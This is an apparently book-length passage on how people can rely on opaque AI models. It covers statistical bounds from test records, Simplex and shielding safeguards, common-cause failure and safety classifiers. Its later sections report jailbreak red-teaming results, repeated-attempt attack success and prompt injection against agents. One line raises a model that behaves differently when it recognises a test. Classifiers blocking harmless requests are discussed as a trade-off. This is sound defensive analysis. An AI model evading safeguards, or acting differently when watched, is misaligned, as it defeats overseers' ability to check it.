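This is harder to apply to the refund agent, because nobody has a three-rule model that can read a customer's complaint and answer it. Rudin says interpretability is much harder to define for images, where deep learning has greatly improved performance, but that researchers can build in some forms of it without losing accuracy. The shop could still follow part of her advice by deciding refunds with a short list of written rules and using the opaque model only to read messages and draft replies.

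Hatherley and colleagues accept that a readable model may be less accurate, but argue that patients may still do better with it. Doctors who dislike an opaque model may not use it. Studies have found that people often reject an algorithm after seeing it make even a small mistake, particularly if they are experts or find the algorithm opaque. Accuracy may also matter less than it appears. In one study, some pathologists wanted a tool only to point out suspicious areas, which they would then examine themselves.

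Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose doctors alone detect 80 of every 100 tumours, an opaque model detects 95 and a readable model detects 90. If doctors follow the opaque model half the time and the readable one nine times in ten, whether or not the model is right, they will detect about 88 tumours with the opaque model and 89 with the readable one. But if they followed the opaque model two-thirds of the time, they would detect 90 with it, slightly more than with the readable model.

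So the argument depends on how doctors behave. Hatherley and colleagues do not cite a trial in which patients did better with a less accurate, readable model, and claim only that this could happen in some cases. That possibility is enough to answer anyone who would always choose the more accurate model, but it gives a hospital no reason to prefer the readable one until somebody has tested how its doctors use both. The hospital might also get better results by training doctors to use the opaque model.

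### Experiments on explanations and reliance

Doctors can also trust a model too much. Véliz and colleagues wonder whether transparency would prevent this, since a doctor who can retrace a recommendation is easier to hold to account for following it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested a similar hope on ordinary people in the apartment-price experiments at Microsoft Research. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* reports four of these experiments, with 3,800 participants in total and hypotheses registered in advance.

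For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 1,250 people in the US through an online marketplace for small paid tasks and randomly assigned them to five groups. Four groups had a model that used either two or eight facts about each apartment and either showed or hid its calculation. The fifth group had no model. All four versions of the model gave identical predictions, so any difference between those groups had to come from the presentation. After ten practice apartments, participants saw twelve more. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price.

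People who saw the two-fact model's calculation were best at guessing its predictions, so they understood it better, but they did not make better use of it. On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than the participants, yet those who understood it better followed it no more closely than the others. On the last two apartments, which had more bathrooms than bedrooms, seeing a calculation made people worse at correcting the model's mistake.

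Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used the later experiments to look for the reason. The second used prices typical of the whole US instead of New York, and the results hardly changed. In the third, participants estimated each price before they saw the model at all. Those who then saw the calculation corrected the model's mistakes better than participants who saw it in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants also saw a note saying that an apartment was unusual, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the calculation essentially disappeared. The researchers conclude that the calculation had probably overloaded people with information, so they overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms.

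Participants in the first experiment received a flat $2.50 however well they did, so a doctor with a patient's life at stake might take more care than they did. The experiments still suggest two cheap measures for the employee who approves large refunds, neither of which requires anyone to understand the model. The shop could flag unusual orders, and it could ask the employee to decide before seeing the agent's recommendation.

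### What a clean test record can show

Scientists who generalise from a sample always risk being wrong, with or without AI. Peters (2024) therefore suggests in *Living with Uncertainty* that insisting on full transparency before trusting an AI system's results may be too demanding. In some cases people can calculate how much uncertainty remains after a set of tests.

Suppose employees at the shop read 3,000 randomly chosen conversations and find none in which the agent revealed another customer's address. The agent may still do it occasionally. If it does so in a fraction p of conversations, the chance that n independent conversations are all clean is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives the highest rate that remains plausible. When p is small, this is very close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. With 3,000 clean conversations,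 the highest plausible rate is about 1 in 1,000.

Statisticians call this a 95% upper bound. It means that an agent with a failure rate above 1 in 1,000 would pass such a test less than 5% of the time, not that an agent that passes has a 95% chance of being that safe. If a developer tested twenty agents that each had a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, about one would pass by luck. Failures raise the bound quickly. One failure in n trials gives a bound of about 4.7/n, so a single leaked address in 3,000 conversations moves it to roughly 1 in 630.

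The number of trials grows in proportion to the safety that people want to show:

| Upper bound on the failure rate | Clean trials needed | Time at 500 conversations a day |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | Less than a day |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6 days |
| 1 in 1 million | 3 million | 16 years |
| 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 16,000 years |

For a machine that runs continuously, engineers count hours instead of conversations. If a regulator allowed one fatal failure in a billion hours, the manufacturer would need about 3 billion hours without one, or roughly 340,000 years, to support that figure by testing alone. Running 10,000 copies at once would cut this to 34 years, but the product would probably be obsolete by then.

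Whether a bound of 1 in 1,000 is good enough depends on how much harm a failure does. It allows for about 100 wrong payments in 100,000 refunds. If the payment system never returns more than the price of an order, and an average order costs $60, the shop would lose around $6,000. A model that sets chemotherapy doses for 100,000 patients could have the same clean record and give 100 of them the wrong dose.

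The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble real use. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models* describes a neural network for reading X-rays that was using the word "portable" in the images, which identified the type of machine, not anything about the patient's body. Its earlier results would have been a poor guide to its accuracy at a hospital with different equipment. Durán and Jongsma note that IBM's Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable at a cancer centre in New York and a hospital in Copenhagen. The shop might test its agent in March and then have very different customers in December. The assumption does not hold at all when a customer tries to trick the agent, because she chooses the inputs most likely to make it fail.

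The trials must also be independent. Suppose the shop writes 30 test conversations and has software reword each one 100 times. That makes 3,000 conversations, but if the agent responds the same way to every version of a conversation, the shop has run only 30 trials, and the bound is about 1 in 10. Shen's point about determinism is the extreme case, where the same input always produces the same output, so running it 3,000 times is no better than running it once. Copies of a model have a similar problem, since 10,000 cars with the same software may all make the same mistake on the first icy morning.

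The model must also stay the same. Strictly, the count returns to zero whenever the developer updates the model, because the old trials tested a different program. In practice, a small update probably leaves most behaviour unchanged, but the shop can't tell from the calculation which behaviour that is. The shop could ask the developer to keep the old version available until the shop has tested the new one. This would not help with the closed factory, where circumstances change even though the model stays the same.

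Finally, a track record counts only the failures that somebody recognises. If the employees who read the conversations miss half of the leaked addresses, the bound doubles to 6/n, or 1 in 500. The 3,000 conversations give no bound on dangerous repair advice if the employees are not looking for it. The record would also be worthless if the model could recognise a test and behave differently during it.

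Evidence that a system is safe from very rare failures has to include more than the model's clean record. For example, a payment limit can prevent an absurdly large refund, and an engineer can check that limit without running billions of trials.

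## Simple safeguards around an opaque model

The payment limit is one of a family of designs in which an opaque model proposes an action and a simple component that people understand permits, blocks or replaces it. Engineers developed these designs for machines such as robots, aircraft and nuclear reactors, where they could not prove that the most capable part of the system was safe. They have worked out fairly precisely what the simple component can guarantee and under what conditions.

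### The Simplex architecture

The computer scientist Lui Sha described the Simplex architecture in his 2001 paper "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". Crenshaw (2008) sums it up as a way to combine two algorithms and get the safety of one with the features of the other. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) compares it to a driving instructor's car, which has two steering wheels and two sets of brakes.

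The architecture has three parts. An advanced controller does the job well, but nobody can guarantee that it is safe. A safe controller does the job less well, or simply stops, but engineers can analyse it fully. A monitor switches control between the two. The advanced controller is often a neural network, though *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) says it can also be a human pilot.

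Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built a small example around a Furuta pendulum. A motor turns a horizontal arm, and a rod swings freely at the end of the arm. The controller must move the arm so that the rod stays balanced upright. The design works like this:

1. Engineers write the safe controller, a short formula that sets the motor's voltage according to how far the arm and rod are from where they should be.
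2. They estimate the recoverable region, meaning all the angles and speeds from which that formula can bring the rod back to balance. Nobody can calculate the region exactly, so they use a smaller one that should lie inside it.
3. Every two milliseconds, the monitor calculates an index that is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the smaller region.
4. While the index is below 1, the neural network controls the motor. When the index reaches 1, the monitor switches to the safe controller.
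5. The network gets control back only when the index has fallen below 0.1. Without this gap, the two controllers might keep swapping.

The index is **x**<sup>T</sup>*P***x**, where **x** lists the two angles and two speeds and *P* is a fixed table of 16 numbers. The monitor needs only a little multiplication to make its judgement. This takes less than half a microsecond and doesn't depend on how the neural network works. This network had only 769 parameters, but the same monitor could supervise a network with billions if that network answered in time.

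When Nesti and colleagues gave the pendulum a strong push, the network began to lose control of the rod, and the monitor switched to the safe controller, which recovered the balance. However, one very bad command could in theory throw the rod beyond recovery before the next check, so the monitor ought to predict the next state instead of checking the present one. Nesti and colleagues left the prediction out because computing time was short, their estimate of the recoverable region was cautious, and the problem never occurred in their experiments. That is a reasonable choice for a pendulum in a laboratory, but it means that the part of the system that was supposed to be provably safe relies partly on observed behaviour.

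Other researchers have changed the basic design. In the traditional version, the safe controller keeps control permanently after a switch. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) added a way to hand control back and to retrain the neural network after its mistakes. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) showed that even the fallback can be opaque if the system checks the fallback's commands as it runs, so people need to understand only the check. In one case study, neural networks kept groups of F-16 aircraft from colliding even though the networks occasionally produced unsafe commands.

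### Shielding

Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, distinguish switching, as in Simplex, from shielding. A shield leaves the advanced controller in charge but rejects or changes any action that would take the system outside its safe region. A system can use a shield for single bad actions and a switch for when the advanced controller has become unreliable altogether.

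Shields are particularly useful in reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results. The program has to make mistakes to learn, but if it is steering a real robot near a staircase, a mistake could make the robot fall.

Suppose the robot can move up to three squares per turn and can change its speed by only one square per turn. A naive check that only blocks moves ending on the stairs can act too late. If the robot moves three squares and ends up two squares short of the stairs, it must move at least two squares on the next turn and at least one on the turn after that, so it will fall.

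The engineer therefore works backward. After a move of three squares, the robot needs three more to stop. After a move of two, it needs one more, and after a move of one, it can stop at once. So the shield allows a move of three only if at least six squares ahead are free, a move of two only if at least three are, and a move of one only if at least one is. If the program selects a move of three when five squares are free, the shield reduces it to two. These three comparisons keep the robot off the stairs from the start of training, before the program has learned anything.

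Zheng and colleagues say that such designs separate capability from authority. However capable the program is, it may affect the world only within the limits the safeguard sets. The shield's limits, though, come from the engineer's model of the robot. If the floor is wet and the robot slides one square further than expected, the shield's comparisons use the wrong numbers.

### What the safeguard needs

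Somebody first has to state what counts as safe. Zheng and colleagues note that an instruction such as "maintain a safe distance" is imprecise until people specify the circumstances. Nesti and colleagues had to define safety for a small self-driving rover in a corridor. They defined three zones by the distance to the nearest obstacle. The safe controller limited the rover's speed to 1.5 metres per second in the first zone and 1 metre per second in the second. In the third, it stopped the rover until a person allowed it to continue. They found suitable numbers by experiment because the wheels slid on the floor. They also made the side zones smaller than the most cautious choice, because larger ones would have stopped the rover constantly in a corridor two metres wide.

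The monitor also needs reliable sensing. Zheng and colleagues note that if the software that interprets a car's cameras misses a pedestrian, the later checks may work correctly but still treat the street as if no pedestrian were there. The rover's safe controller used a laser scanner because distances estimated from camera images are less accurate. But the neural network steered by the same scanner, so a fault could have given both of them wrong data.

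A safeguard must have enough time to intervene. When the researchers threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within the 100 milliseconds between scans. At its top speed of 3 metres per second, the rover travels 30 centimetres in that time before it starts to brake. The refund agent is much easier to stop in time, because a payment can wait for as long as the check takes.

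Finally, the fallback has to be safe in the situation that triggers it. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) describes an Airbus A300 that stalled several times in a row in 1997. A monitor treated any roll faster than 40 degrees per second as a sign of faulty data. The aircraft really was rolling that fast, but the monitor reset part of the electronics, and the pilots' displays went blank while they were trying to recover. The monitor worked as specified, but its designers had chosen a poor sign of a fault and a response that was dangerous when the sign was wrong.

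### Guardrails in operating-system kernels

The kernel is the core of an operating system. Among other things, it decides which program runs next and how much memory each program gets. Programmers have traditionally written rules for these decisions, but machine-learned policies can do better on average. In *How I learned to stop worrying and love learned OS policies*, Saxena, Chen and colleagues (2025) say that kernel developers are reluctant to use learned policies, partly because such a policy may occasionally behave very badly and nobody can easily find out why.

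They propose that developers write guardrails for such policies. Each guardrail has a property that should hold and an action to take when it doesn't. Some properties concern the model's inputs, for example that they resemble its training data. Others concern its outputs, such as never allocating more memory than the machine has, or the behaviour of the whole computer, such as never leaving a task waiting for more than 100 milliseconds. The action may be to record the problem, replace the model with an older policy, retrain it, or shut down less important tasks. Software then turns the guardrails into monitors that run inside the kernel.

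Saxena and colleagues tested the idea on LinnOS, a model that predicts whether a storage drive will respond slowly. If it predicts a delay, the system can send the request to another drive with a copy of the data. Sometimes the model is wrong and a request goes to a slow drive. The guardrail checks once a second whether such mistakes exceed 5% and, if they do, turns the model off. In the run they show, the average delay after the guardrail acted was lower than when LinnOS ran without it.

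This guardrail protects less than a shield does, because it acts only after many requests have gone wrong. It suits the kernel because one slow request does hardly any harm. The shop could likewise turn its agent off when complaints about rude replies exceed some rate, but this approach would be unsafe for chemotherapy doses, where a single error can seriously harm a patient.

Saxena and colleagues considered methods such as shielding, which often need a model of the system to verify against. Such a model is hard to build for an operating system and only approximates what the computer does, so developers would still have to monitor the real system. They also warn that guardrails may interfere with one another. If correcting one violation causes another, the system may swing back and forth between them. This could happen in the shop if one rule paused the agent whenever refunds rose too quickly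 and another restarted it whenever customers had waited too long.

### Layers of protection and the hierarchy of controls

Saxena and colleagues compare their guardrails to those on a highway, which let drivers move freely but keep them away from dangerous places. The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which announces a longer paper on the subject, suggests that the concept of a guardrail may be too simple and looks to safety engineering for more specific ways to control the risks of AI.

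The word "guardrails" can mislead because it covers safeguards that deserve very different amounts of confidence. A highway guardrail stands at the fixed edge of a road and stops a car regardless of why the driver swerved. A payment limit works in much the same way, but an input filter has to recognize which inputs are dangerous. A company that says it has "guardrails" may have either.

Safety engineers have two more precise ideas, the first of which is layers of protection. A chemical plant may have a control system that keeps the pressure normal, an alarm that calls an operator, an automatic shutdown, and a valve that releases the pressure if everything else fails. Each layer is there in case the earlier ones don't work. SE-ML's *Apply Layered Guardrails to ML System Behaviour* recommends the same for machine learning, with checks on the system's inputs, outputs and operation, so that several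 independent checks must fail before harm occurs.

The other idea is the hierarchy of controls, which workplace safety specialists use to rank measures by how dependable they are. For the refund agent it might look like this:

| Level | Workplace example | Refund agent |
|---|---|---|
| Eliminate the hazard | Stop using a toxic solvent | Remove the agent's ability to issue discount codes |
| Substitute something safer | Use a milder solvent | Let the agent give store credit, which the shop can cancel, instead of cash |
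| Engineering controls | Enclose the machine | Cap each refund in the payment system |
| Administrative controls | Train workers and set procedures | Have an employee approve refunds above $200 |
| Protective equipment | Give workers gloves | Insure the shop against fraud |

Removing a capability is better than filtering its outputs because a filter has to succeed every time. If the agent can issue discount codes and a filter checks each one, the shop has to worry about the filter's miss rate, tricks nobody has thought of, and whether a model update will change the kinds of mistakes the agent makes. The shop avoids these problems if the agent has no access to discount codes.

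Removing a capability can make the agent less useful. Customers may have liked the discount codes, and an agent with no capabilities would be completely safe but useless. Removing the agent's ability to issue codes may also not be enough. If the agent can email the marketing department, it may be able to persuade an employee to issue the code, so preventing the harm may take more than deleting one function.

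### The refund agent's residual risk

Residual risk is the risk that remains after the safeguards have acted. Suppose a retailer uses the refund agent for a million tasks a day, and the agent attempts something harmful in 1 task out of 1,000. That is 1,000 harmful attempts a day. A check with a miss rate of 1% lets through 10 of them, or 1 in every 100,000 tasks.

This calculation assumes that the check is equally likely to catch every harmful attempt, but the error that causes an attempt may also cause the check to miss it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. For example, the payment system may compare each refund with the price of the order but rely on the agent for the order number. If the agent misreads the number of a $30 order as that of a $300 order, it may try to refund $300. The payment system will then look up the same wrong order and approve the refund.

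Suppose 10% of the harmful attempts defeat the check in this way. Then those 100 all get through. The check also misses 1% of the other 900, or 9, so the total is 109 a day instead of 10. If each costs the retailer $60, it loses about $6,500 a day instead of the expected $600. In general, if *h* is the number of harmful attempts, *c* the share with a common cause and *m* the miss rate for the rest, the number that get through is *h* × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × *m*).

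The formula also shows where improvements are worth making:

| Change to the safeguard | Harmful actions that get through each day |
|---|---|
| None | 109 |
| Reduce the miss rate from 1% to 0.1% | About 101 |
| Add a second check with the same weakness | About 100 |
| Reduce the common-cause share from 10% to 1% | About 20 |

Making the check ten times better or buying another like it hardly helps. The retailer would do much better to take the order number from the customer's account instead of from the agent. This costs little and removes a source of error that the agent and the check share.

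A test could easily hide the problem. If engineers wrote the test cases themselves, with the correct order number in each one, they would measure a miss rate of 1% and expect 10 failures a day. If the retailer instead measured the check on a fair sample of real harmful attempts, it would find a miss rate of 10.9%, and the simple multiplication would give the right answer.

A fuel emergency on an Airbus A340 in 2005 shows how a system and its safeguard can fail from a common cause. Littlewood and Rushby explain that two computers controlled the pumps that moved fuel between the tanks, with the healthier one meant to be in charge. Both had faults, and the one that the system rated healthier could not send commands, so no fuel was moved. A separate device monitored the fuel level and could raise a warning, but the aircraft suppressed that warning unless both computers had failed. Both the pumping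 and the warning failed because the system wrongly treated a computer as healthy. Two engines stopped, although other tanks held plenty of fuel, and the crew landed in Amsterdam. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers had suppressed the warning to avoid false alarms.

### A simple channel that may be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby also found a case in which multiplying two probabilities is easier to justify. Their work began with Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system runs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody could plausibly claim that this much code had no faults, so the system was required to fail on no more than 1 in 1,000 demands (occasions when the reactor needs to shut down). The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler, so it might have no design faults.

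Experiments have shown that it is unsafe to estimate how often two systems will fail together by multiplying their failure rates, even when different people build them, because some demands are harder than others for both. Suppose 1% of demands are hard, and each system fails on a tenth of the hard ones and on none of the rest. Each then fails on 1 demand in 1,000. Even if nothing else links their failures, they fail together on 1 demand in 10,000, a hundred times more often than the 1 in a million that multiplying their rates would give. To correct the figure, engineers would have to know how difficulty varies across all demands, and they rarely do.

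Littlewood and Rushby replace the second failure rate with the probability that the simple system is imperfect, meaning that there is at least one demand on which it would fail. Let *p*<sub>A</sub> be the probability that the complex channel, A, fails on a randomly chosen demand, and *p*<sub>B</sub> the probability that the simple channel, B, is imperfect. Then:

P(both fail on a random demand) ≤ *p*<sub>A</sub> × *p*<sub>B</sub>

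The proof takes three steps:

1. The whole system fails only if A and B both fail. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, that it fails whenever A does. The chance of system failure is then at most the chance that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. B's imperfection is a fact about B as a whole, and does not vary from one demand to the next. Knowing it therefore gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand, so the chance of both is the product of the two probabilities.

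B counts as "perfect" here if it never allows the critical failure, even if it has minor defects. The proof assumes that people have defined the critical failure correctly, that either channel can make the system safe by itself, and that the two channels share almost no components. It does not cover hardware faults.

This product is easier to defend than a product of two failure rates because it needs no assumption about which demands are hard. Its second step already allows for an imperfect B failing on exactly the same demands as A. The evidence for *p*<sub>B</sub> is also of a different kind, and engineers can gather it only if B is simple. They read B's design, test it and perhaps prove mathematically that it obeys its rule, then judge how likely they are to have overlooked something.

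Littlewood and Rushby derive a similar bound for systems that operate continuously, with B monitoring A, which is closer to the refund agent's situation. Suppose the agent attempts an excessive refund in 1 task in 1,000, and engineers think there is a 1% chance that the payment limit has a flaw. Leaving shared causes aside, the bound is 1 in 100,000, the same as for the check with a 1% miss rate. But that check lets through 10 harmful actions a day, whereas the limit most likely never lets any through, with a 1% chance that it is flawed and lets through as many as 1,000 a day. The retailer can reduce that chance before launch by examining the limit more closely, and if a single excessive refund gets through afterward, the retailer will know that the limit needs replacing.

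The limit also protects better than a filter against people who attack the system. Suppose a customer finds a trick that makes the agent request an excessive refund every time, so that *p*<sub>A</sub> becomes 1. The bound is then *p*<sub>B</sub>, or 1%, because nothing the customer types can make a perfect limit fail. A filter with a 1% miss rate lacks this protection, since the customer can keep trying until she finds a message that it misses.

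In practice, nobody knows *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> exactly, and beliefs about them can affect each other. If assessors see A fail in a test, they may begin to wonder whether the developers understood the requirements for B. Littlewood and Rushby deal with this by setting aside a probability *C* for causes that would defeat both channels. The chance of failure is then at most:

*C* + (1 − *C*) × *P*<sub>A</sub> × *P*<sub>B</sub>

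The capital letters stand for the assessors' estimates when no common cause is present. For a well-designed system, Littlewood and Rushby suggest 1 in 100,000 for *C*, 1 in 1,000 for *P*<sub>A</sub> and 1 in 100 for *P*<sub>B</sub>, which gives about 2 in 100,000. Half of that comes from *C*. If assessors improved both channels' figures to 1 in 10,000, their product would fall to 1 in 100 million, but the total would stay at about 1 in 100,000. These numbers are expert judgements, not measurements, and Littlewood and Rushby admit that nobody yet had experience of estimating the probability of imperfection. A later paper by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, still treats the dependence between an assessor's beliefs about the two channels as a difficulty.

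A monitor can also fail by raising an alarm when nothing is wrong. The more complex channel can't compensate for this, so preventing false alarms depends entirely on the monitor. Littlewood and Rushby argue that if a false alarm is harmful, as it was on the stalling A300, engineers need much stronger evidence that the monitor will never raise one. If the payment limit wrongly blocks a refund, an employee can release it the next morning, so much weaker evidence is enough.

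### What people still have to understand

All of these designs still require people to understand the safeguard and its surroundings, which they have a better chance of understanding than the model. Nesti and colleagues needed to know how the pendulum moves and how quickly their computer could respond, but not why their neural network moved the arm as it did.

Understanding the surroundings is often the harder part. Littlewood and Rushby recommend that engineers take a monitor's rules from the system's safety case, a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. They advise against copying the rules from the monitored software's specification, which may itself contain the mistake. On the A340, a monitor that watched how the fuel was distributed between the tanks would probably have raised the alarm much earlier, with little risk of a false one. An engineer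 has to understand how fuel moves around an aircraft to think of such a monitor.

The same is true of the shop. The payment limit makes only a simple comparison, but somebody has to know where the order number comes from, whether the ledger records partial refunds, and whether any other program can pay customers. An auditor can learn all this without looking inside the model.

But the ledger can't be used to catch unwanted promises or dangerous repair advice. A check for those has to interpret language, and software that does this well is usually another opaque model. It will almost certainly fail on some input, so *p*<sub>B</sub> is practically 1, and Littlewood and Rushby's bound is then no better than it would be without the check.

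## Safeguards that are themselves AI models

Most of the harm people could do with a general-purpose chatbot starts with text or computer code, so developers train other AI models to recognise dangerous text and code.

### Why fixed rules miss most misuse

A rule against the word "explosive" would block a student's question about mining, and an attacker could get around the rule by using another word. Fixed rules do even worse in computer security, where attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. A company may want a model to search its software for flaws to fix, and a criminal may want the same search.

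In 2026 Anthropic published how its safeguards categorise cybersecurity requests to its Claude Fable 5 model. It prohibits writing malware but treats taking malware apart to see how it works as benign. Other work falls between the two, such as breaking into a company's network to test its defences, which security professionals do every day. Anthropic says that whether such work is legitimate depends on who is doing it and with what authorisation. Users can lie about both, so even a safeguard that interpreted the text perfectly could not always tell legitimate requests from harmful ones. Anthropic expects to block such work until it can limit access to people it knows to be legitimate.

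### What each safeguard can observe

Developers combine several measures because each has different information to work with:

| Measure | How it works | What it can observe |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | The developer trains the model to decline harmful requests | The conversation, as the model itself interprets it |
| Input classifier | A second model blocks a harmful request before the main model answers | The user's message, but not the answer |
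| Output classifier | A second model checks the answer as it appears and can cut it off | The answer and, in some designs, the message that led to it |
| Account monitoring | Software or staff look for suspicious patterns and can restrict or ban a user | Many conversations from one account, often after they have ended |
| Restricted access | The developer offers the riskiest abilities only to people it has checked | Who the user is, but not what they will do later |

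Developers rely heavily on refusal training, although it is not a safeguard in the narrow sense. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes tests of GPT-6 Astra against jailbreaks, which are prompting techniques that get past a model's refusals or safeguards. In the cybersecurity tests, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and its predecessor refused 59%. OpenAI also makes the model refuse a wider range of requests from accounts it considers higher risk, and at first allowed only a small group of testers to use it for advanced security work.

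When Anthropic's biology classifier flags a request to Fable 5, Anthropic passes the request to a less capable model rather than leaving it unanswered. This resembles the fallback in the Simplex architecture, except that nobody can fully analyse the less capable model. Anthropic relies instead on that model being less able to give dangerous help.

Developers can build classifiers from written rules that anyone can read. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an earlier paper on Anthropic's system, describes a "constitution" that defines which content is harmful and which is permitted. The researchers used it to generate large numbers of artificial examples, then trained the classifiers on them. An auditor can read the constitution and disagree with it, but cannot tell from it whether the classifiers follow it.

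People still have to decide whether to trust an opaque safeguard, and if they can't examine the classifier's workings, they have to judge it by its behaviour. This is easier than judging the chatbot, because the classifier has one narrow task and testers can check its answers more easily than everything a chatbot might write. An attacker also has to defeat the chatbot and the classifier at once. How much protection this adds depends on whether a common cause can defeat both.

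### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic reports that its first classifiers increased computing costs by 23.7% and refusals of harmless queries by 0.38%. In a public contest with cash rewards, one participant found a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on many different harmful requests.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes the successors. The original output classifier judged answers without seeing the messages that had prompted them, so the researchers replaced the pair of classifiers with an "exchange classifier", which considers messages and answers together. To save money, they then added a cheap classifier that screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a better classifier. In the final system, the first screen is a linear probe, a simple formula that takes a weighted sum of internal numbers the chatbot has already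 computed while writing its answer. Nobody has to know what those numbers mean to use the probe.

| System | Relative cost | Serious jailbreaks found | Attempts | Share of live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

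The attempts came from a red team, people the developer pays to attack its own system. They looked for a single strategy that would make the chatbot answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A jailbreak counted as serious if it got the chatbot to answer more than five of the questions at least half as fully as an unprotected model would. The red team spent about 1,736 hours on the final system and found one serious jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find. No strategy got the chatbot to answer all eight questions to that standard.

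The figures for compute use and refusals are good evidence, because the final system ran alongside Claude Sonnet 4.5 on a month of real traffic. The evidence that it resists attack better than its predecessors is weaker. If it were as vulnerable as the two-stage system, the red team would have found about 1.7 serious jailbreaks on average in 198,000 attempts, so finding one doesn't show much improvement. The reward programme had found no jailbreak of the two-stage system that answered every question in similar detail to an unprotected model, but Cunningham and colleagues mention that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks with substantial effort and automated tools.

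The closest the paper comes to reporting a miss rate is in a test on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from earlier red-teaming. With the probe alone, set so that it refused 0.1% of ordinary conversations, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded. The true figure may be higher, because the researchers counted an attack as stopped even if the probe flagged it partway through the answer. Combining the probe with a separate classifier worked better than combining two separate classifiers, apparently because the probe and a classifier shared fewer mistakes than two classifiers did. This is encouraging for anyone worried about common-cause failure, although the test used attacks that people had already tried.

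### Why most alarms are false

Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier catches 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. It flags 95 harmful requests and about 10,000 harmless ones, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags are correct.

This is the base-rate problem. When harmful requests are very rare, even a low false alarm rate produces many more false alarms than correct flags. If the false alarm rate were halved, fewer than 2 in 100 flags would still be correct. The 0.05% refusal rate in live traffic is therefore probably close to the false alarm rate, since nearly everyone the system refuses is likely to be harmless.

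Whether this matters depends on what the developer does with a flag. A harmless user who gets a refusal can often rephrase the question or look elsewhere. If the developer instead reported every flagged user to the police, more than 99 of every 100 reports would be wrong.

A second check can help. Suppose a slower classifier re-examines the flagged requests, again catches 95% of the harmful ones, and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. About 90 harmful and 100 harmless requests remain flagged, so nearly half of the flags are now correct, and a staff member could reasonably read all 190. But this assumes that the second classifier doesn't repeat the first one's mistakes.

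Several flags on one account are stronger evidence than a single flag, but weaker than they appear, because false alarms cluster on certain users. A security researcher or a virologist may trigger them repeatedly, while most users never see one. An average over all traffic does not show this concentration. In *Claude Opus 5*, the commentator thezvi notes that safety classifiers had triggered 42% of the time on one benchmark, which fell to 5% with the newer Claude model.

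Developers can trade one kind of error for the other by changing how suspicious a request must look before they block it. Anthropic blocks some requests that it considers probably harmless, so that fewer harmful ones get through. It calls this a "safety margin", and made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. It later adjusted the biology classifier to block far fewer harmless requests.

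A developer can count a classifier's refusals in live traffic but not its misses, because the harmful requests it misses look like ordinary ones. The developer has to estimate the miss rate from test attacks, and real attackers may behave differently.

### Attackers who choose their inputs and try again

A classifier with a 5% miss rate would prevent 95% of harm if every attacker sent one typical message and gave up, but attackers can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker would have a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts and a 95% chance in 60. Once she finds a method that works, she can reuse or share it, and the miss rate is close to 100% for anyone who knows it.

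Testers have to measure how often attacks succeed over repeated attempts, because real attempts are not independent and the 3/n bound doesn't apply to inputs that an attacker chooses. According to Anthropic figures reported by VentureBeat, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 in coding environments succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, the success rate would have reached about 38% after ten and 99% after a hundred. The difference is probably because almost every attack fails in some situations, while in others an attack succeeds within a few attempts. Even so, the single-attempt figure alone greatly understates the danger.

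In another test, safeguards reduced successful prompt injection attacks but didn't eliminate them. In these attacks, someone hides instructions in material that an agent reads, such as a customer's message to the refund agent. VentureBeat reports that when Claude Opus 4.6 operated a computer through its graphical interface, attackers succeeded by the 200th attempt in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a constrained coding environment, the same kind of attack failed all 200 times, even without safeguards. Limiting where an agent works may therefore protect it more than adding a filter.

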